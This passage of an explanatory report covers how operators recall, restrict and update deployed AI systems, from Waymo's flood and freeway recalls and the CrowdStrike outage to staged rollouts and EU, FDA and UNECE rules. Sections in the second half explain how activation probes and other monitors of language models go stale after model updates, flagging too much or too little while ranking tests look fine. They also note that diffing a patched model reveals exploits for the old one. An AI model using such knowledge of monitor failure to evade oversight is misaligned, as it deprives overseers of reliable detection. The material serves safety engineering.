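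NHTSA accepted the restriction only as a temporary measure. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the agency recorded "Remedy Not Supplied" and required Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

The restriction failed within weeks, when a storm in Atlanta flooded streets before the National Weather Service had issued a flash-flood advisory. One passenger told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that her robotaxi got stuck in a flooded church car park while trying to pull over, and an agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later, she said, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Waymo said official alerts are only one input to its weather monitoring. It did not answer a question about floods with other causes, such as a burst water main, which a weather-based restriction would miss. The Next Web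 reported that the company paused service in five cities.

Riders in San Antonio waited much longer than a day for the service to return. Waymo suspended operations there after the April incident. It had resumed driving without customers by mid-May, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* (2026). KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026) reports that rides resumed in September, after software updates that included the ability to detect floodwater.

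Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) says that by October Waymo considered the problem fixed. Waymo's view is weaker evidence of a fix than the amended report NHTSA had asked for, which would have to describe the remedy. Waymo still relied on central restrictions, and in November it withdrew its Bay Area cars before a forecast storm.

### Freeway construction zones

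The second recall concerned cars that drove at speed into parts of a freeway closed for construction. In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drove past signs closing the entry ramps. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it improved how the cars identified closures and responded to them. That first fix did not cover every way into a construction zone. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones separating an open lane from a closed one.

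NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons: the software put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or it did not recognise the construction zone. After reviewing these incidents on 19 May, Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it had found and dealt with the root causes.

Waymo began updating its cars' software 29 days after the Bay Area incidents and finished updating all 3,871 cars 13 days later. Without a restriction, the cars could have made this mistake for a total of about 137,000 vehicle-days after the incidents, assuming that Waymo updated them at a steady rate. Restricting all the cars after one day would have cut that total to about 4,000.

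The final remedy included new software that recognises construction zones better and gives them higher priority over other hazards. The software also slows the car when it might be inside a zone, which limits the danger if the first two changes fail. Waymo made further changes to spot planned closures in advance and to let remote assistants do more if a car still enters a zone.

NHTSA's letter of 17 June, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), describes the remedy as still under development, although Waymo had begun installing it the day before. According to the amended report of 2 July, freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, four days before the last cars were updated. This could be safe because Waymo knew which cars had the new software and could keep the others on city streets. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following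 Mishaps, Recall*, expected freeway rides to return to the Bay Area later, in the days after 30 July.

The fix did not keep the cars out of closed lanes for long. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a sensational account that cites a later filing, lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and filed another recall on 19 November, with the remedy still in development. It reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

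Waymo attributes the new incidents to "unusual circumstances". That could mean the June fix was incomplete, or that the cars had a different fault with the same result.

### Why some restrictions work better than others

The freeway restriction was easier to enforce than the flood restriction because it depended only on the map, which identifies freeways. The flood restriction also depended on predicting the weather, so it could fail whenever the prediction was wrong. An operator that can't predict a hazard reliably has to impose a wider restriction, such as suspending service across a whole city, and lose more rides.

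Restricting where a device operates does little to contain some faults. On 8 May, a Waymo car stopped for an officer who was directing traffic, lost sight of him behind passing vehicles, drove on and hit another car, according to AutoSpies. An officer may start directing traffic at any junction, so Waymo could not just remove those places from the map. Waymo began the updates in mid-September, according to AutoSpies, and finished them on 6 November, almost six months after the crash, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

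A restriction can also move the danger elsewhere. A robotaxi that avoids freeways drives more on city streets, where it meets more pedestrians and cyclists. The restriction was probably worthwhile while the cars were driving into construction zones at speed, but an operator should also count collisions on the alternative route.

### Checking that the fix worked

Installing new software on every car in a fleet may not fix the problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* concerns a fault in Waymo software released from 20 August 2025 onwards. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo found this through field monitoring, released new software on 5 November, and said that all affected vehicles had it by the end of that month.

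A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo reported the fix fully installed, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The Austin school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then moved while a student was crossing. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

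The lack of citations is encouraging, but it does not show that the violations stopped. Citations, like complaints, include only violations that someone reports, and the months since March include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

A better test would count encounters with stopped school buses. Suppose the old software failed at one bus in 1,000. By the rule of three, a fleet that still had the fault would have about a 5% chance of meeting 3,000 stopped buses without a failure. If the cars met 200 a day, the test would take 15 school days. A fix installed in June couldn't be tested this way until the new school year, so it would make sense to keep a restriction near schools until then.

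### What ownership makes possible

Waymo could restrict its cars within a day because it owns all of them, knows which software each one runs, and can change where they may drive. According to the recall reports, it did not have to notify any owners or dealers because it owns the cars. Passengers only buy rides, so a restriction means a longer or cancelled trip for them, and they cannot postpone the restriction.

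NHTSA's usual procedure is designed for a much slower process. It requires eight quarterly progress reports and then three annual ones, or about five years of follow-up. This makes sense for cars whose owners may have moved, sold the car or ignored the recall letter.

An operator with central control may still be slow to use it. In the autumn, Waymo stopped all freeway driving only after California intervened, weeks after the first incident AutoSpies lists. An operator loses revenue during a restriction, and its own staff decide when the evidence justifies one. This is a good argument for letting a regulator impose restrictions too.

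A command that can keep thousands of cars off freeways could also stop them all in traffic if someone sends it by mistake or steals the means to send it.

### Devices whose owners decide

Phone owners can postpone an update for weeks or refuse it. Suppose a million phones have a faulty safety monitor and 5% of their owners never install the fix. Of the other 950,000 phones, half of those still faulty get the fix each week. They wait about 10 days on average, for a total of 9.6 million phone-days with the faulty monitor. The 50,000 phones that never update add 50,000 phone-days every day, so after just over six months they account for more exposure than all the others combined.

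App developers can sometimes force an update by blocking the old version from opening. This is a poor choice for a safety monitor unless the fault itself causes harm, because the user has no monitor until the update arrives. A scam detector that misses one new kind of scam is still better than none, so the developer could leave it running and warn users about the scam it misses. Some phones will never get the fix, because the manufacturer no longer supports them or the updated model needs more memory than they have.

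Owners of industrial and medical machines may have good reasons to delay installing a safety fix. A factory might have to stop production to install new software and then check that a robot still places parts accurately. A hospital may need to test an updated pump with its other equipment. If each customer chooses its own installation date, the manufacturer can't assume that every machine is protected on the day it releases a fix.

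A contract could treat restrictions and updates separately, so that the manufacturer could lower a robot's top speed immediately while the factory chose when to install the new model. But reducing a pump's maximum dose during an operation could harm the patient. It would be safer to alert the staff at once and apply the new limit when they confirm that the pump is ready.

The manufacturer also has to know where its machines are. A factory may have resold a robot or replaced its computer without telling the manufacturer. If the robot has not connected for a year, the manufacturer can't tell whether it has been scrapped or is still in use with the old software.

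An air-gapped plant, which has no network connection to the outside, is even harder to reach. Staff carry each update in on a storage device, usually after testing it. If they install updates only during a shutdown every six months, the average wait is three months. Ten such plants with one affected device each would add about 910 device-days, a tenth of the total for the 10,000-device fleet in the earlier example.

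Isolation makes it harder for an attacker to exploit a fault from outside, but it doesn't stop a model from misreading a temperature trend. The supplier can still phone the plant with a temporary restriction, such as running the heater under conventional control until the next shutdown. This works only if the plant has kept its conventional controls usable and the supplier has an up-to-date contact list. The supplier also relies on the plant to report that someone has followed the instruction.

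### Models that nobody can recall

A developer cannot recall a language model once people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer can publish a corrected version and delete the old one from its own site, but existing copies keep working offline and other sites may keep distributing them. Users may also have retrained or compressed the old model and shared the results under new names, so the developer can't count the copies that still have the fault. If each copy has an independent owner, there is no central list of devices from which to calculate an exposure window.

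Publishing the fix may help attackers. If the new version refuses a kind of request that the old one accepts, anyone can compare the two and learn what to try on the old version. The developer usually still has good reason to publish, because keeping the fault secret would leave well-meaning users exposed.

Other companies can help replace some copies of the old model that the developer can't reach. A cloud provider that hosts the old model can replace it for its own customers, and an app store can require apps to use the new version. Neither can do anything about a copy on someone's own computer. Protection against that copy has to come from the places where its output could cause harm, such as a bank that checks unusual payments.

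Free access to the weights helps when the developer is slow or has closed down. A hospital with the necessary skills can correct the model itself and install the new version the same day. But this doesn't reach people who don't want the fix, such as someone who keeps the old version because it writes convincing scam messages.

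## Keeping models and monitors matched across a fleet

Updating a model can break its monitor. Engineers choose a monitor's thresholds to suit one version of the model, and the next version may behave differently enough to make those thresholds wrong. When this happens, the monitor keeps returning results, but it flags far too much or far too little.

A rule that limits a robot's speed works with any driving software, and a guard model that reads only finished text can often stay in place when the main model changes. Monitors that read a model's internal values are the most likely to break when the model is updated, because retraining can change what those values mean.

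### How a threshold goes stale

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal values and gives each request a score. Suppose harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones score 3, and both groups follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of the harmless requests and 75% of the harmful ones. If an update moves every score by the same amount and the threshold stays put, the results change a lot:

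| Effect of the update | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% |
| All scores rise by 1 | 9% | 95% |
| All scores fall by 1 | 0.04% | 37% |

In every row, a random harmful request has a 98% chance of scoring higher than a random harmless one, so a test that checks only this ranking shows no change. Counting flags can also mislead the operator. When the scores fall, the monitor starts to miss most harmful requests, but false alarms also drop from 100 to 4 in every 10,000 harmless requests, which looks like an improvement.

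The effect in real models can be just as large. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless requests, then replaced the underlying models with updated public releases. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case, replacing the original Mistral-7B model with its chat version raised false alarms from 1.01% to 15.12% but barely changed the probe's ranking of requests. A later update to the chat version cut detection from 73.8% to 36.5%.

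Most of the failures came from turning a raw text-predicting model into one that follows instructions, which an operator is unlikely to do on a device already in use. But the threshold also failed in two of the eight comparisons involving models that already followed instructions, which is too many to skip the check.

The simplest repair is to run a stored set of harmless requests through the new model and choose a new threshold that flags 1% of them. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim report results for this repair, the average false-alarm rate returned to within 2% of its target. The detection rate doesn't always recover as fully. For the Mistral chat model, it was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% with the new threshold. The operator therefore also needs some known harmful requests to measure how many the monitor still catches.

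### When internal values change meaning

Retraining the model may move the information a probe needs into a different combination of internal values. The probe then ranks examples less accurately, and choosing a new threshold can't fix that.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested whether monitors called probes still work after a model is updated, using two open language models and twelve kinds of update. Compressing a model by rounding its numbers caused a sharp drop in probe performance in at most 3.3% of comparisons, depending on the method, and made no probe unusable. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on new examples, caused a sharp drop in 43% to 54% of comparisons and made about 14% of probes unusable. Probes that looked for personal information suffered most. For a phone maker, this suggests that compressing a model to fit the phone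 is less risky for the monitor than fine-tuning the model.

The updated models usually still contained the information the probes needed. When Duan retrained probes on these models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Retraining needs labelled examples, so Duan also tried a repair that works without them. It runs the same requests through both versions of the model and calculates how to convert the new internal values back into the old ones. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, though by a lenient standard that required recovering only half of the lost performance.

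Shire and Kim tried two conversions of this kind. Both preserved the ranking, but the false-alarm rate missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests of one and in 13 tests of the other. An operator who repairs a probe this way should still choose a new threshold afterwards.

The two studies differ on how often the ranking gets worse. By Duan's criteria, none of Shire and Kim's 18 main comparisons would count as a failure. This may be partly because Shire and Kim chose the depth in each model where the probe worked best and averaged over the words of the request, while Duan read only the last word or word fragment, at six fixed depths. Both studies used language models of nine billion parameters or fewer, so they give little evidence about monitors for robots or cars.

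### Mismatched versions across device, gateway and cloud

A version mismatch can also occur between machines, for example when robots get a new monitor but the gateway keeps its old alert rule. Suppose the gateway raises an alert when three robots in an aisle reject camera images in the same minute. If each robot wrongly rejects an image in 2% of minutes, independently of the others, three given robots cause a false alert once in 125,000 minutes, or about every 87 days of continuous work. If a new model comes with a monitor that wrongly rejects images in 6% of minutes, false alerts become 27 times as common, or about one every three days.

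*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a similar problem in an imaginary hospital. One AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another watches patients afterwards and uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm. The supplier of the first system retrains it on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The second system may now perform worse because it was tuned to the old estimates, even though its own supplier hasn't changed it.

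During an update, the model, monitor, thresholds, gateway software and cloud software can each be old or new, which makes 32 combinations, too many to test in practice. If the operator releases the model, monitor and thresholds as one bundle, only eight remain. Updating the cloud first, then the gateways and finally the devices leaves four, as long as the new cloud and gateway software also work with the old bundle.

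On a delivery robot, the change could work like this:

1. The robot downloads the new bundle into spare storage while the old one keeps running. The bundle lists the gateway and cloud versions that engineers tested it with.
2. Once parked, the robot checks those versions and restarts with the new model, monitor and thresholds together.
3. It runs a few stored images and compares the monitor's scores with those the engineers recorded.
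4. If the scores differ, or the robot fails to start twice, it returns to the complete old bundle.

The robot needs enough storage for both the old and new bundles. Rolling back also restores any fault the new bundle was meant to fix, so the operator should keep any interim restriction in force until the new bundle is known to work. Each record the robot sends should include the bundle's version number. Otherwise, cloud software could treat a difference between two monitors' scoring scales as a real change in conditions.

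### What a small trial group can find

Operators can limit the damage from a bad bundle by releasing it to a few devices first. In a fleet of 4,000 vehicles that each operate 10 hours a day, a 1% trial group has 40 vehicles and accumulates 400 hours a day. By the rule of three, a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once takes less than a day of testing if the fault occurs once in 100 hours, 7.5 days if it occurs once in 1,000 hours, and 750 days if it occurs once in 100,000 hours.

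Enlarging the group each week helps, but a rare fault can still get through:

| Week | Share of the fleet | Total hours so far | Chance of having seen a 1-in-1,000 fault | Chance of having seen a 1-in-100,000 fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2,800 | 94% | 3% |
| 2 | 10% | 30,800 | Nearly 100% | 27% |
| 3 | 50% | 170,800 | Nearly 100% | 82% |

The trial group also has to resemble the fleet, so the operator should choose vehicles from every city and hardware version. The operator should compare them with similar vehicles that still run the old bundle.

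Some faults appear only when most of the fleet has the update. If a new model makes cars request help from remote staff more often, 40 cars add little to the staff's work, but 4,000 could cause a backlog like the one during the San Francisco blackout. The operator has to multiply the trial group's requests by 100 and compare the result with the number its staff can answer.

Vehicles can also run the new bundle in the background while the old one stays in control, which engineers call shadow mode. Using the whole fleet cuts the time needed to find a 1-in-100,000 fault from 750 days to 7.5. However, each vehicle needs enough computing power to run two models, and the operator learns what the new model would have chosen but not how other drivers would have reacted.

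### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to a security monitor sent more than 8 million Windows computers into a loop of crashes and restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The monitor, Falcon, is made by the security company CrowdStrike and runs on each computer, where it looks for signs of an attack. Falcon also uses AI models on the computer, but this update contained detection rules rather than a new model. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company released the update at 04:09 UTC to collect data on possible new attack techniques.

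The cause was a version mismatch, which CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains. In February, the company had introduced a type of rule that could use 21 inputs, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's checking program was written for 21, so it approved rules that used all of them. The mistake went unnoticed for months because the tests and the early rules accepted any value for the last input. On 19 July, a new rule required a specific value for that input. When the software tried to read the missing input, the computer crashed.

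Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where one error can crash the computer. Falcon also loads early in startup to catch attacks that begin there. This is probably why restarting often failed to help, since the computer could load the faulty rule again before it received the correction. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) says that more than 97% of its Windows monitors were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July.

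A short trial would almost certainly have revealed the fault, because the computers crashed soon after they received the rule. But even a 1% trial would have been too large, since 1% of 8 million is 80,000 computers. A company with that many customers should test first on its own machines and then on a few hundred others.

By the end of July 2024, CrowdStrike had changed its tools to check that the number of inputs matched, and had added a check to stop the monitor from reading past the last input. It now sends new rules to a small trial group and then to successively larger groups, pausing at each stage to collect data, and it can roll the rules back. The company also hired two outside firms to review its code and process.

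Customers can now also choose when and where they receive new rules. This lets a hospital protect its most important computers from a bad update, but delaying every rule also delays protection against new attacks.

A central rollback can't reach a computer that crashes before it connects, so each device should be able to return to its last working bundle by itself. If the old monitor fails as well, an office computer might reasonably start without it and warn its owner, but a delivery robot should stay parked.

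### When a fix is urgent

Releasing a fix slowly prolongs the harm when the old version is already causing accidents. Suppose a known fault causes one accident per 10,000 hours of driving, so a fleet of 4,000 vehicles, each driven 10 hours a day, has four accidents a day. Engineers have a fix, but it has a 5% chance of introducing a worse fault that causes one accident per 100 hours. If the operator releases a bad fix to every vehicle and withdraws it a day later, the new fault will have caused 400 accidents.

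Releasing the fix everywhere at once therefore leads to an average of 20 accidents. The three-week release in the table above leads to about 67, nearly all caused by the old fault in vehicles still waiting for the fix. The best choice is to try the fix on 1% of the fleet for one day and then release it to everyone, which leads to an average of about five accidents. One day is enough because a fault that occurs on average once every 100 hours has a 98% chance of appearing in the trial's 400 hours.

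The result depends on the 5% figure, which an operator can only guess from its past releases. It also changes if the operator can restrict the vehicles first, as Waymo did before it finished its freeway fix. Waiting then means fewer rides instead of accidents, so the slower release is better.

Detection rules raise the same conflict. CrowdStrike sends them out quickly because attackers change their methods quickly, and a rule could be useless by the end of a three-week trial. A one-hour delay to test on a few hundred computers would have done far less harm than the July failure did.

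### Devices that learn separately

Models across a fleet can also come to differ without any central update, because each device may keep learning from its own surroundings. A robot might adapt to the lighting in one warehouse, and a phone's language model to its owner's way of writing. This can make each device better at its job, but it makes the devices harder to monitor together.

Shire and Kim's experiments show how far copies of a model can drift apart. They trained copies of Mistral-7B on three different collections of text, with the same number of examples in each, and kept the same type of probe and its original thresholds. After 100 training steps, the false-alarm rate at the worst-affected depth in each copy was:

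| Training text | False alarms compared with the target |
|---|---|
| General instructions | 1.4 times |
| Safety conversations (HH-harmless) | 12.3 times |
| Safety examples (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 10.5 times |

Training meant to make the model safer disrupted its monitor most. The HH-harmless result is less reliable because some of the test requests appeared in the training conversations, but the other safety collection produced a similar result. The researchers deliberately chose different kinds of text, so models on phones in ordinary use might diverge less. Even so, one threshold would not have suited all three copies.

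Evidence from separate versions is also harder to combine. If 4,000 robots are split into 100 groups of 40 that each behave differently, finding a rare fault unique to one group's version takes as long as it would in the 1% trial group. Experience from the other groups still helps find faults in shared parts, but the operator may not know which parts are shared.

Applying the same fix to every robot becomes less reliable for the same reason. For example, an operator might train a correction that helps the original model recognise wet tram tracks. A robot that has adapted to dark warehouses may use the same internal values to recognise shadows, so the correction could make it worse at recognising them. The operator would have to test the fix on many adapted versions, or reset every robot to the original model and lose what each had learned.

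Federated learning is a partial solution. Each device trains on its own data and sends the changes to a central service, which averages them and returns one shared model. The raw data stay on the devices, and the whole fleet has the same version again after each round. But the shared model may not suit any particular warehouse very well, and the devices drift apart again if they keep adapting between rounds. Nazar, which adapts image models on phones, makes one version for each cause, such as snow, rather than one for the whole fleet or one for each phone.

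An operator can also let each device change only a small add-on to the model and keep the rest fixed. The device can remove the add-on if something goes wrong, and it can record the version numbers of both parts. After each change, it could use a stored set of harmless inputs to set a new monitor threshold. With 1,000 inputs and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold depends on the ten highest scores, so the real rate could easily be a third higher or lower than intended. A larger set would give a more accurate threshold but take longer to run.

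Separate learning has one safety advantage. If every device runs the same model, one unusual input or attack could defeat them all (a common-cause failure), whereas versions that differ may fail at different times. This advantage is hard to rely on, though, because copies of one original model probably share most of its weaknesses.

### Rules on changes after approval

Many monitors belong to products that a regulator has approved, so even changing a threshold can raise the question of whether the product needs new approval. If every adjustment needed it, manufacturers would have a reason to leave outdated thresholds in place. American and European regulators address this by letting manufacturers describe some changes in advance.

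In the United States, a maker of medical devices can include a predetermined change control plan in its first application to the FDA. The maker can then carry out the approved changes without a new application, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024). The plan has three parts: the planned changes; the method for developing, testing and introducing them; and an assessment of their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

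The maker of a heart monitor could use such a plan to keep its model and alarm matched. It might propose to retrain the model every year, choose a new alarm threshold each time, and release the two together only if they pass a fixed test on stored recordings. The plan can't cover a change nobody thought of. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also explains when a change still requires a new submission.

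UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires road vehicle manufacturers to have a system for managing software updates. According to the software company itemis, they must check whether each update, including those installed by cable in a workshop, affects the vehicle's existing approval. An identification number shows which approved software a vehicle is running. UL, a safety and certification company, says a vehicle must also be able to return to its previous state if an update fails.

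These requirements help prevent version mismatches inside the car, but they may not cover a monitor in the cloud, so two cars with the same identification number could behave differently if one receives instructions from a newer cloud service. The rules are still developing. According to documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs, officials spent much of 2026 discussing how widely to apply the identification numbers, and a revised guide to the regulation went before the UN's vehicle-rules forum in June.

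Under the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements. Schnurr explains that such a modification is one that was not planned for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after sale, the European Commission's *Article 43* exempts changes that the provider specified in the original assessment and documented. A provider that expects to adjust its monitor after every update should therefore describe its adjustment method in the original assessment, especially since Schnurr lists new safety thresholds among the changes that could affect compliance.

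An AI monitor may itself count as high-risk. Under the 2026 amendments, published on EUR-Lex, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce certain risks. Many runtime monitors fit that description, but whether they count as high-risk also depends on the product and on whether the product needs an independent assessment.

In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Schnurr's hospital is a difficult case for those guidelines, because the risk estimator's update follows a plan and nobody modifies the alarm system, yet the two together may become less safe. The estimator's supplier can't test every system that uses its results and may not know which ones do. The hospital knows which of its own systems use them, so it could require advance notice of each update and test the alarms before accepting it, if it has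 the staff.
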